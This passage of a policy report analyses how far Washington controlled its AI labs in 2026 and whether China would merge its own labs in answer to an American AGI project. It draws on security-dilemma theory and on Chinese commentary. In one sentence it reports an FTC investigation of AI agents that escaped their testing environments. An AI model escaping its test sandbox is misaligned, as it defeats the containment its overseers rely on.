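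Anthropic chose the restricted release, so it was not state control. The NSA's use of Mythos was operational integration, and probably the most consequential example so far, given reports that the agency was looking for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

Trump then turned what Anthropic had done into a procedure that other labs could follow. Under his executive order of June 2, the NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and work with them to choose those partners. The order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), makes all of this voluntary and states that nothing in that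 section of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

This is visibility, the first degree of state control, in a weaker form than under Biden's 2023 order, which was mandatory. The help in choosing partners comes closer to conditional permission, since the government would have some influence over who gets a model first. But a lab could skip the whole process and still release its model. The order was nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22 (Pompilio 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*), so the White House had evidently settled on this approach some time before.

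### The June 12 directive

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued a directive that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline. This was the temporary restriction, described earlier, over Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic remained a private company under the same management throughout.

The directive was the strongest form of conditional permission because officials used it to decide whether customers could keep using products already on the market. Genesis, the June 2 order and Project Glasswing all depended on a lab's consent, and even the Pentagon's designation concerned only what contractors and agencies could buy.

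The promise in the June 2 order did not protect Anthropic from this. Trump had written only that the order's section on testing did not authorize licensing, and he had not given up any power the government held under other laws. The order remained legally voluntary, but labs now had to consider what officials might do if they first learned of a problem after a model's release. A lab that feared a recall had reason to accept the smaller burden of showing them the model 30 days early.

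Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this pressure has changed the labs' behavior. When a company delays or alters a model after a private conversation with an official, neither the company nor the official has much reason to announce it.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By early October, Trump had also persuaded most of the leading American AI companies to sign a one-page safety accord. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk among the signers. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The accord has no penalties or timeline, so it does not belong on the scale. It is only a sign of which companies want to stay on good terms with the president.

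On September 29, Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Readers abroad could easily misread the change, because the federal government now uses the term for AI of any kind, not just the superhuman systems that Aschenbrenner had in mind. The first "SI supercomputer" that the Department of Energy reports deploying is Lux, which runs scientific workloads, and the department's "SI tools" are the existing products of the companies in the Genesis consortium.

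The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, is a coordinating committee, despite its name. Four officials lead it: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director; and Emil Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump's announcement gave it the job of coordinating federal efforts to keep America in the lead (quoted in ABC News, 2026, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*).

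The Force had no budget or legal authority at its launch, as Stan pointed out. It cannot order a lab to do anything, but its members can use the powers of their own offices. Ferguson was already doing so through the FTC, which had opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, over AI agents that had escaped their testing environments. The commission can demand documents and testimony from companies, so this visibility is compulsory. The investigation gives the state more control over the labs than the accord does, and it required no new institution.

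### An AGI project, soft nationalization or improvisation

Genesis is the best evidence for the claim that Washington has started a government AGI project. The president compared it to the Manhattan Project, and it is run by the Department of Energy, which inherited the bomb laboratories. Agencies and companies have pledged about $7.5 billion. Its small start doesn't rule out such a project, since the American bomb program grew out of a committee whose first grant was $6,000. Genesis joins federal supercomputers, secret data and the AI labs' own models, so a president could also redirect it toward AGI fairly quickly.

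The US government has not decided to launch an AGI project. Private labs still build the strongest American models and choose what to train, and the Energy Department mostly uses their work. The department's Genesis Mission neither pays the labs to build AGI nor tries to build it in a government facility, and Congress has so far declined to give Genesis the money the White House requested.

Soft nationalization is a more plausible description, since a veto over releases qualifies. Between February and June 2026, officials threatened to compel Anthropic's services under a wartime law, tried to cut it off from every military contractor, and took two of its models off the market. An appeals court then accepted a justification for excluding Anthropic that could apply to any of its competitors. On this view, the formal rules hardly matter, because every lab has seen what happened to Anthropic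 and will usually give the government what it wants before officials insist.

Washington's control over the labs remains limited. Anthropic mostly resisted government pressure. It kept both of its restrictions on military use, beat the contractor boycott in court, got its models back online and went public in November. Microsoft and Amazon turned down the president's accord in person. The June 12 directive amounted to a veto and briefly gave the government decisive say over two models. But that veto was temporary, and Trump's own order disclaims any standing rule that labs need approval for each release.

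The evidence best fits improvised intervention, because a government carrying out a plan to take over its AI labs would probably have contradicted itself less. The administration called Anthropic a threat to national security while trying to sign a contract with it, and sought its help with Mythos a few weeks later. It ruled out licensing under its June 2 order, then recalled two models ten days later. At the start of October, Trump said he would name an AI czar within days, then announced a committee of officials who already had other jobs. One of those officials was investigating companies that the committee was supposed to coordinate with.

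Improvised measures can still create lasting powers. A president who did want control of the labs could use the NSA's classified threshold, the appeals court's ruling and the precedent of the June directive. Adding mandatory testing before release would be enough to turn these into soft nationalization. So far, Beijing has had to react to export controls, the NSA's use of Mythos and a lot of official talk about superintelligence, but not to a funded American effort to build AGI. Whatever China has done with its labs therefore cannot be a response to such an effort, although some of it could be preparation for one.

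## The argument that China would answer in kind

If Congress did fund an American effort to build AGI, the usual expectation is that China would pool its own labs in reply. People who expect this rarely set out their reasoning in full. It takes five premises:

1. Beijing would notice the American project.
2. Beijing would see it as a threat.
3. Beijing would believe that AGI was near and would give a decisive advantage to whoever built it first.
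4. Beijing would judge that consolidating its own labs was the best answer.
5. Beijing would be able to carry the consolidation out.

If all five are true, China would consolidate its labs because of the American project. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33 percent. The chance of consolidation could be higher, because China might also consolidate its labs for domestic reasons.

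### What critics of an American project predict

Researchers who oppose an American project have published the most careful work on how China would respond. They predict a faster race, theft, sabotage or war, but not a merger of Chinese labs.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), written a month after the commission's recommendation, grants two assumptions that advocates of a race make. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and the other is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. The paper argues that a race would be disastrous under those assumptions. China would fear that an American superintelligence could disable its nuclear deterrent, so it would have reason to attack American data centers and chip plants before the project finished, or to steal the models.

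They think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if China did not understand what superintelligence meant, if Washington could hide its progress, or if China thought it had a good chance of winning. The last case would require a very close race in which almost all AI development went toward superintelligence. This is the closest they come to predicting consolidation, but a country could devote nearly all its AI resources to superintelligence while leaving them in several labs.

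Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. China therefore does best by matching what the United States does. With these payoffs, it should hold back as long as it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that Washington will too. An openly funded American race would bring that chance close to zero, so the model implies that China would race in return. But the model includes only two moves, racing and holding back, and leaves out how a racing country organizes its labs.

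Barnett and Scher (2025) make a similar prediction in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, without a formal model. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development. They expect that a "US National Project" would alarm other nations, and that China might join an arms race or threaten to sabotage the American effort. They rate the risk of war as high. They define the project broadly, so Washington might centralize all frontier development, champion one developer, "or something else". If Washington backed several labs at once, China would not be answering in kind by merging its own.

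Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that no country is certain to race, but that a country that does can convince its rival that racing is necessary. The belief that a race is inevitable could therefore be self-fulfilling. To support their view that no race was under way in 2025, they pointed out that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many frontier models were open-weight. Some of this evidence is now out of date, since Chinese state-owned investors have put billions of yuan into DeepSeek. But both researchers still held that view in October 2026. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" but may feel compelled to if the idea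 of a race takes hold.

Gwern's scenario of a Chinese national emergency is closer to a response in kind, but the emergency effort it describes would not have to take place in a single lab.

### The security dilemma

These predictions draw on an idea from international relations. Jervis (1978) observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. For example, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could cut Germany off from its trade and colonies, whether or not the British intended to.

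There is no world government to guarantee that a rival will keep its promises, so two states may both arm even if both would prefer to have fewer weapons. Jervis compared them to hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who suspects that another will leave to chase a rabbit has good reason to chase one first. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is the same game with numbers added.

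Each side's fear can then increase the other's. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later article on Jervis's work, explains that the dilemma provides the rational basis for what he called the spiral model, in which states that want only security still end up as rivals. Misunderstanding makes the spiral worse, because a government that knows its own weapons are defensive may assume that other governments know it too. When a rival arms out of fear, the first government takes this as proof of aggression and arms further. Jervis's example is a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, at which Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation that felt threatened by the treaty must have a guilty conscience. American officials could make the same mistake over AGI by treating a frightened Chinese response as proof that China had been racing all along.

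Jervis also found a British army memorandum from 1903 about building a railway toward the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, but it did not consider what would happen if neither did. Kuiken argues that the United States should move first on an AGI project whatever China is doing, and likewise does not consider the possibility that neither country starts one.

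Under the theory, whether a state matches a rival's move depends largely on how badly it would suffer if it fell behind. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to show itself because the sea protected it. Austria could not, because it had strong neighbors on all sides. Americans later disagreed about whether the United States could wait to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the country could safely let the Soviets get ahead for a while, and supporters thought catastrophe would follow. If China's leaders believe they can follow a few years behind in AI without suffering much, they have no need to rush, as Britain had none. But if they believe that a short American lead would be permanent, they are in Austria's position and cannot wait.

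### McNamara on action and reaction

Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, applied similar reasoning to nuclear weapons in a speech in San Francisco on September 18, 1967. He said that a nuclear buildup by either side, or even a realistic possibility of one, would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", whatever the two governments intended. *Action, Reaction* (2014), an Arms Control Wonk article by the arms-control scholar Michael Krepon, reprints the central passage.

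The Soviet Union had begun to deploy defenses against ballistic missiles, and some Americans wanted a heavy defensive system of their own. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), McNamara warned that such a system would give the Soviets a strong motive to increase their offensive forces until they had canceled the American advantage. The reaction he feared most was therefore more Soviet missiles, the cheapest way to defeat a missile defense, rather than a copy of the American system. By the same reasoning, China would answer an American AGI project with the cheapest way to offset it, which might be stealing the models.

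McNamara also explained why reactions tend to be large. In *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967), an extract from the same speech, he said that planners had to assume "a worst plausible case" about a rival's forces and intentions. He had gone further in private in December 1962, when he advised President Kennedy to take any reasonable estimate of the strategic forces the country needed, double it, and buy that. Chinese planners who worked this way might respond strongly to an American project that was still small, or prepare for one that Congress had not yet funded.

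### Pressure from within

McNamara's speech is the best-known statement of the action-reaction theory, but it is also evidence against it. After warning about the arms race, he announced that the United States would build a limited missile defense anyway, ostensibly against China. That decision owed a great deal to American domestic politics, and Krepon refers readers to a 1972 essay on the subject by Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and senior members of Congress wanted missile defense, and President Johnson had an election coming.

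The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked the theory in 1974 as a "portentous tautology". The complaint is partly fair, because if any Soviet program can count as a reaction to some earlier American one, no evidence could refute the theory. Someone could make the AI version irrefutable in the same way by treating every Chinese policy since November 2024 as an answer to the commission. Wohlstetter also pointed out that for much of the 1960s American intelligence underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would build, whereas a spiral of exaggerated fear should have produced overestimates.

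Wohlstetter cast doubt on the reaction but did not fully explain what drove weapons programs instead. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, and Frederic Morris took up that question in *Armaments and Arms Control* (1975). They emphasized the military services, the laboratories and the bargaining between them, which can keep a program going whatever the rival does. According to *winning arms races*, even the Manhattan Project continued after it had become obvious that neither Germany nor Japan had a real bomb program to beat.

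Both sides in this debate had policies to defend. McNamara's followers used the action-reaction theory to argue against new weapons, and Krepon thinks Wohlstetter's real complaint was that the United States was not competing hard enough. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive 1.1* (2021) reprints an older critique from Wohlstetter's side, which calls the simple version of the theory incorrect and objects to its use against missile defense. Trachtenberg, writing for the same hawkish institute, denies both that American buildups cause enemy buildups and that American restraint produces enemy restraint. Harold Brown, a later defense secretary who supported arms control, similarly said that the Soviets built up both when the United States did and when it slowed down.

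Krepon's judgment seems fairest to the record. He held that the superpowers always competed but did not always match each other's moves, and that they reacted most strongly in particular periods, such as the late 1960s, when new missile technologies were maturing. This kind of theory can't establish in advance that China would react to an AGI project. Jervis also acknowledged that his approach locates conflict in states rather than in bureaucracies or interest groups. In China, those groups include ministries, state investment funds and city governments, not all of which would gain from a merger of the labs.

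Domestic pressure can also push the United States to race. Rendall and colleagues quote a study by AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which concluded that people and organizations linked to the United States were almost entirely responsible for creating and promoting the story that China is racing to superintelligence. They add that much of the lobbying has come from the technology industry.

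### One outcome, two causes

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and pacifist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, put this problem into equations. In his model, a country arms faster when its rival has more weapons and when it has standing grievances of its own, and more slowly when its existing weapons are already a heavy burden. The same equation can describe state control of AI labs. Let C be the level of Chinese state control and U the level of American state control, both on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 10. Then

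rate of change of C = kU + g − aC

where k is how strongly China reacts to American control, g is domestic pressure for control, and a is resistance from companies, local governments and anyone else who bears the cost. Control stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

C = (kU + g)/a

Suppose a is 0.5 and American control has reached 5. If China reacts with k = 0.2 and has domestic pressure of 1, then C = (0.2 × 5 + 1)/0.5 = 4. If China instead ignores the United States (k = 0) but has domestic pressure of 2, then C = (0 + 2)/0.5, which is also 4.

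The timing of China's actions does not solve this problem. Suppose both versions of China start at C = 2, with American control (U) at 0 and domestic pressure (g) at 1. Washington then launches its project, and U jumps to 5. The reacting version responds to that jump. The indifferent version ignores it, but a chip shortage on the same day raises g from 1 to 2. Chinese control follows the same path in both versions, reaching about 2.8 after one year and 3.3 after two on its way to 4. An observer would see an American project followed by Chinese consolidation and could not tell which version of China this was. Such a coincidence is plausible, because a breakthrough in AI could raise U and g at once.

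An observer could distinguish the two versions if American policy changed while conditions inside China stayed the same. If Washington canceled its project, C would fall to 2 in the reacting version and stay at 4 in the indifferent one. The reaction could also run in the opposite direction. The Carnegie Endowment found that Beijing relaxes its control when it feels behind, which would make k negative, at least for regulation. With k = −0.2 and domestic pressure of 3, C again comes to 4.

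If the United States reacts to China in the same way, control in both countries grows without limit only if the product of the two reaction terms exceeds the product of the two resistance terms. With reactions of 0.2 and resistances of 0.5 on both sides, the products are 0.04 and 0.25, so each government prompts the other to increase control somewhat, and then control levels off in both countries.

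An important limitation of Richardson's approach is that it combines state shares, chip allocation and mergers into a single number for control. A rise in C from 2 to 4 might mean that Beijing had bought stakes in seven separate labs. Even a perfect estimate of k would show only that China had responded, but not that it had copied the US.

### Noticing the project and fearing it

Beijing would almost certainly notice a large American project. Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is unlikely because China could watch energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' activity. Barnett and Scher note that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each cost about half a percent of American GDP in their peak years, which would be roughly $150 billion a year today.

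Chinese analysts would find it harder to tell what the project was for. A satellite image of a data center does not show whether the government or a company controls the models inside, and American companies are already building enormous data centers. Analysts could miss a government takeover carried out through contracts and classified agreements. They could also infer a project that doesn't exist, for instance from the name of Trump's "Super Intelligence Force".

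Whether Beijing felt threatened would depend on the kind of project. Jervis argued that leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, and that a state reacts faster and more strongly to another that it is already disposed to see as an enemy. Chinese leaders would be more likely to feel threatened by the race that the commission openly called for than by a fund that paid dividends to American citizens. Beijing already faces export controls and American intelligence agencies that use frontier models, so an AGI project would add to an existing threat. The size of China's response would depend on how much it added.

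### Capability or ownership

A more basic objection is that China would respond to what American AI can do, whoever owns it. A private model that can break into Chinese networks is as dangerous to China as a government model with the same ability. Aschenbrenner assumed something like this in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, where he thought it likely that the Chinese Communist Party would have launched a "formidable AGI effort" before Washington started its own project.

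The best reply is that ownership affects how other governments interpret a capability. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for certain purposes, which a government laboratory could not have done. Private labs also have to sell their models to ordinary customers, so they have uses for computing power other than war. Jervis argued that the security dilemma is milder when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. A company that sells coding tools looks less like a weapons program than a secure government site does, even if both have trained the same model. And when a government spends heavily on AGI, it reveals that its own experts take AGI seriously, which a company's sales pitch does not.

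This reply is convincing for a secret project with military aims, but private ownership is already becoming less reassuring to Chinese officials. Reports suggest that the National Security Agency used Mythos against Chinese networks while Anthropic was privately owned. The more classified work the labs do, the less a formal takeover would change what Chinese officials believe about them. Ownership would then matter mostly as a signal of how far Washington was prepared to go.

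### Near and decisive

Katzke and Futerman assume that states understand what superintelligence would mean, and they say openly that they don't argue for this. The assumption is fair for their purpose, which is to show that advocates of a race contradict themselves. If China does not believe in superintelligence, the US loses its main reason to race. But their paper is not evidence that China would respond, because they assume the awareness that a response would require.

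Rendall and colleagues give a reason to doubt that awareness. They think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it is still theoretical and they have no concrete evidence of it. Policymakers might also accept that AGI is coming without thinking that it would be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered capability levels. A leader at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, so a follower who stayed close would be safe. China's leaders might also expect most of AI's benefits to come from using it widely in factories and offices, in which case a slightly better American model would not worry them much.

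The argument is partly circular, because an American project could itself change what Chinese leaders believe about AGI. They would respond because they thought AGI was decisive, and they might think so because Washington had spent $150 billion on it. If so, the project would provoke China considerably more than its technical results justified. China's response would therefore depend largely on what its leaders already believe.

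### From speeding up to merging the labs

The largest gap in the argument is the step from China having a strong reason to act to China consolidating its labs. Even if Beijing noticed the project, feared it and believed that AGI was near, it could respond in another way.

China could respond in many ways without consolidating labs such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. It could steal the American models, which might be easier than building its own. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported a common view that AI companies had reached only the second or third of five security levels, the fifth of which would be enough to stop a determined effort by a powerful state. China could also give several labs more money, buy more chips for all of them or push its chipmakers harder. It could threaten sabotage, as Barnett and Scher expect. Or it could negotiate. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel,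 Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

China might plausibly merge its labs if their main constraint is a shortage of chips, since pooling would ease it. A single organization could also keep its members from repeating one another's experiments. These are probably the best reasons to consolidate, and they depend more on China's chip supply than on how the US government organizes its own work. If chips were plentiful, an American merger would give China little reason to merge its labs.

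Fear of the United States could even give China a reason to keep its labs separate. Katzke and Futerman warn that a highly centralized American project would be more vulnerable to a single military attack. A centralized Chinese project would have the same weakness. If the Chinese government expected cyberattacks or sabotage, it might prefer to spread its researchers and data centers across several companies and cities, so that no single failure could stop the effort. Separate labs also let a country try several technical approaches at once, which is valuable when nobody knows which one will lead to AGI.

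People who predict that China would merge its AI labs tend to argue by analogy with the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union responded to that project with a centralized bomb program, so they expect China to respond to a US AGI project with a centralized AGI program. But nuclear weapons had no commercial market, and no Soviet companies were competing to build them. China already has several AI labs that could respond to a US project without the state creating anything new.

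### Carrying it out

Beijing has shown that it can stop a stock-market listing overnight, so it could almost certainly order AI labs to merge. Getting useful work from the merged lab would be harder. Officials can move a company's chips to another building, but a researcher who dislikes the new management can leave, or stay and contribute very little. The labs' outside shareholders and different software would also complicate a merger.

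These difficulties could also deter Chinese leaders from attempting a merger. They would be less likely to choose one if they expected it to delay progress by a year, especially if they thought the United States was only a year from AGI. Beijing might instead pick the strongest lab, give it priority for new chips and leave the others alone. That would concentrate computing power considerably, but it would be closer to backing one company than to a Chinese Manhattan Project.

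### What evidence would help

If Chinese officials or military writers described an American AGI project in detail, including which agency ran it, how much it cost and what it was meant to build, that would be good evidence that Beijing had noticed it. General complaints about American dominance are weak evidence, since Chinese diplomats would probably make them anyway.

Chinese officials' internal documents are better evidence than their speeches to foreigners of whether Beijing felt threatened. Comparing their reactions to different American moves would also help. If they responded sharply to the NSA's use of Mythos but hardly at all to proposals for public shareholding, that would suggest they care more about military capability than ownership.

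How Chinese leaders allocate resources is the best guide to whether they think AGI is near and decisive. Chips are scarce in China, so giving them to a few huge training runs would mean taking them away from factories and ordinary business users, whereas mentioning AGI in a speech requires no such sacrifice.

Evidence of consolidation would include orders to share a training cluster, transfers of researchers between companies, or instructions to some labs to stop training frontier models. Larger budgets for several labs would show only that China was speeding up. Records of officials weighing a merger against theft, subsidies or negotiation would be stronger evidence, but outsiders are unlikely to see them soon. Smaller attempts to pool labs' resources would help show whether Beijing could make a merger work, especially if outsiders could learn how many researchers stayed and whether the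 combined group trained a better model than its members had.

If Beijing had approved a merger of its labs before Washington announced or seriously considered a project, the project could not have caused it. A merger that came afterward would be much weaker evidence about the cause. The most useful test would be an American reversal, such as Congress canceling a project it had already funded. If Beijing then loosened its control of the labs while chips stayed scarce and domestic politics stayed much the same, a reaction to the US project would be the better explanation for the merger. If Beijing kept its labs merged, that would be harder to interpret, because institutions often remain after the reasons for creating them are gone.

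## How Chinese officials and analysts have read American moves

Chinese officials have said little in public about the idea of an American AGI project. Scholars, state media and people at the AI companies have said more, mostly about measures Washington has already taken. Hardly any have asked Beijing to do the same. How much these statements reveal about Chinese policy depends on who wrote them and for whom.

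### Weighing Chinese sources

Speeches by Xi Jinping and statements from the party leadership carry the most authority, because lower officials have to fit their own plans to them, but they are also vague. In the spring of 2023 the Politburo, the party's top two dozen leaders, stressed the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The term can mean either AGI or AI that is merely general-purpose, so someone who read only that statement might have thought China's leaders had committed themselves to AGI. According to ChinaTalk, an American newsletter on Chinese technology, an article in the party's main newspaper, *People's Daily*, used the term in the second sense a couple of months later. It applied the term to systems that can do several kinds of task, and described even those as being at an early stage.

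Foreign Ministry spokespeople address a foreign audience, so their answers show which position Beijing wants to take, and sometimes which arguments it would rather avoid, but not what officials tell one another. Reassuring remarks by senior leaders raise the same problem. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition" over AI, which could be sincere or an attempt to calm Washington.

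*Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, is aimed mainly at Chinese officials. Its essays are a good guide to what an official can safely say, but they do not commit any ministry to act. The *Global Times*, a state tabloid, is a less reliable guide because it routinely attacks the United States and publishes outside experts. Scholars make the most detailed arguments, but outsiders seldom know whether anyone in power reads them. Company founders speak for their companies, not the government, and they have investors and recruits to impress.

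The most informative texts are written for Chinese readers and contain something inconvenient for Beijing. Few of the reactions to American measures meet both conditions, and several were published in English.

### Replies to the 2024 proposal

The clearest Chinese reply to the commission's call for a Manhattan Project is *US Manhattan Project-style AI plan exposes its urge to maintain tech dominance* (2024), an opinion article that Global Times published six weeks after the commission's report. The author worked at the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research institute under the industry ministry.

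Despite the headline, the author mostly admired the plan and thought other nations should take it as a call to put technological innovation first. The author wrote that governments should plan over the long term and work with private companies. When they face a major technological challenge, they should also concentrate and coordinate people, materials and money, because the original project had succeeded by mobilizing the best scientists and engineers in the country and even the world.

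This is the closest thing to a Chinese call to match the American project, but it falls short of one. The author did not name a Chinese lab, propose a budget or suggest a merger, and a government can coordinate resources without merging labs, for example by giving grants to dozens of institutes. Concentrating resources on big tasks is also an old party slogan, so the author may have recognized a Chinese idea in an American plan. The author did not seem frightened either, and discussed AGI as a source of productivity and new industries without suggesting that the first country to build it would dominate the others.

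Su and Jia (2025), two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, criticize the comparison with nuclear weapons that the commission relied on. Their article in a Peking University journal, *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, argues that classing AI and nuclear technology together as "disruptive" overlooks how differently the two work and affect the world. It also argues that casting the United States and China as the superpowers of a new Cold War oversimplifies international politics and ignores everyone else. The article is about global governance, not how to organize labs, but its objection to the nuclear comparison would count against a Chinese Manhattan Project as much as an American one, since the usual case for either starts from that comparison.

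### Two readings of the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's program of AI for science, drew opposite interpretations from two Chinese institutions within seven weeks.

Li Yan directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. In *America's Genesis Mission*, Li (2025) argued that the Manhattan Project succeeded because of specific historical conditions, and that concentrating resources on a single breakthrough does not suit AI or the way countries compete over it. This contradicts the lesson the *Global Times* author drew a year earlier, and it applies to a Chinese national project as much as to an American one. Li was writing in English on a site about US-China relations and may have hoped to talk Americans out of a national project. Still, an analyst who wanted Beijing to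 start one would have had little reason to publish the case against it.

A center at Fudan University in Shanghai took Genesis much more seriously. Its *National Mobilization for the AI Era* (2026) says the executive order has extraordinary strategic weight, and describes the mission as a unified national platform that would turn federal data into a strategic force. The center presented this as an assessment of American strategy, not as a plan for China.

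Fudan's analysts had good reason to call Genesis a "national mobilization." CSIS's *The Genesis Mission* notes that the Trump administration itself presented the program that way, with restoring American technological leadership over China among its aims. The phrase overstates a program so short of money, but the funding troubles became clear only later in 2026. The Fudan paper is a small example of how Beijing could come to fear an American AGI project that does not exist, simply by taking American officials at their word.

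### The Pentagon, Anthropic and the 5 percent stake

The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts believe Washington will not let a company's values override national security once frontier AI becomes a core strategic capability. They drew this conclusion from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and from the Anthropic engineers working inside the National Security Agency. The Review does not name or quote any of these analysts, so it is hard to tell how common the view is.

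Zhou Li, a Chinese essayist who published under his own name, saw less order in American policy. In *从技术变革到全球治理* (2026), written for a Beijing reading group, he noted that American forces had reportedly used generative AI to select targets in Iran while the Pentagon was labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk. He concluded that the US government was deeply divided over who should control AI. His reading fits the events of 2026 better, and it is less alarming for China, because a government fighting its own best lab does not look ready to run an AGI project.

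Zhou also discussed the proposals for public ownership, writing that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was pushing the leading AI companies to consider putting about 5 percent of their equity into a vehicle chosen by the government. He saw this as a sign that Washington was abandoning its traditional hands-off policy. He mentioned the equity proposal alongside Stargate, the $500 billion data center venture that Trump has promoted but private companies are paying for. A Chinese reader would have seen the two as parts of one state program.

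He did not ask Beijing to respond with stakes of its own. He argued that the United States uses AI to entrench its dominance, while China spreads the benefits through openness. As evidence of Chinese success, he cited three separate companies, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, that had all broken through by releasing open-weight models. Elsewhere in the essay, he wrote sympathetically about sovereign AI funds as a way to share the industry's profits with workers. So he objected to the power he thought the American plan would serve, not to public funds in general.

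State media have used Anthropic's models to promote Chinese ones. On July 15, 2026, the state news agency Xinhua published *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系*, which reported that Mythos's hacking abilities had worried people in finance and technology. The article then complained that a few rich countries were building barriers to protect their technological monopoly, and offered open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba as the remedy. This is propaganda, but not for a crash program. An article meant to prepare the public for one would presumably have emphasized the danger that Mythos posed to China.

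### "Super intelligence" and the slowdown debate

Xi made a state visit to Washington in late September 2026. When the US announced the results, it used "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a few days before Trump made the change official. When a reporter asked for the Foreign Ministry's view, a spokesperson said China attached importance to the American position and respected the choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). In the Chinese text, which Science and Technology Daily carried, the spokesperson kept using the ordinary Chinese term for AI.

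The ministry neither adopted the new name nor mocked it. A summit had just ended, and the ministry evidently did not want to treat the renaming as a provocation. Its polite response is not evidence of how Chinese intelligence analysts interpreted the change.

Chinese commentators were much less polite that month about another American argument, over whether to slow AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called on AI companies to slow down for safety, and Republican leaders had replied that a pause would give China the advantage. In a *Global Times* article that the Russian outlet Sputnik republished as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), Chinese experts dismissed both sides. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said American officials wanted to preserve US hegemony and the companies wanted others to slow down while they kept going. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher,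 said Americans assume other countries would treat them the way Americans would treat others.

Zhou Mi was describing one half of Jervis's spiral of mutual suspicion. The article is an example of the other half, because its experts see containment in both a proposal to speed up and a proposal to slow down. The same experts would probably condemn a government AGI project, a private one and a treaty to ban both, so commentary of this kind will do little to help predict how Beijing would react to a particular American project.

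### Calls for a Chinese project, and arguments against one

None of these writers asks Beijing to launch a national AGI project or merge the Chinese labs, but such proposals may well exist. The search for this report covered English-language outlets and some Chinese party and news sites. It did not include a systematic search in Chinese for replies to the commission or for proposals to merge the labs, and internal policy papers are not public.

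Chinese writers also have reasons not to call publicly for consolidation. Xi publicly endorsed open-source AI in July 2026, so a scholar who now proposed pooling the labs in a closed national project would be arguing against the country's leader. State media have taken up his theme by celebrating the number of Chinese companies. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) described Moonshot's Kimi K3 as one member of a "China team" in AI. That phrase could also describe labs under a single management, but Chen and Gu used it to praise the large number of firms.

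Published arguments against copying the United States outnumber those for it. Besides Li's objection to the Manhattan Project model, some scholars doubt that breakthroughs matter as much as Americans think. Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* presents the view of Huang Ping, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, that the capacity to keep innovating under pressure may matter more in the rivalry with the United States than the capacity for breakthroughs. If Huang is right, China does not need to reach AGI first.

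People inside the Chinese labs talk about Anthropic or OpenAI as their rival, not the US government. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translated a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer who expects AI to match his own specialized programming within a year. Liu felt he had to keep working on AI anyway, because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. He did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and he thought the best models should be open and cheap for everyone. He sees a race, but not one that calls for a national project, and a closed government lab would defeat his goal of keeping the best models open.

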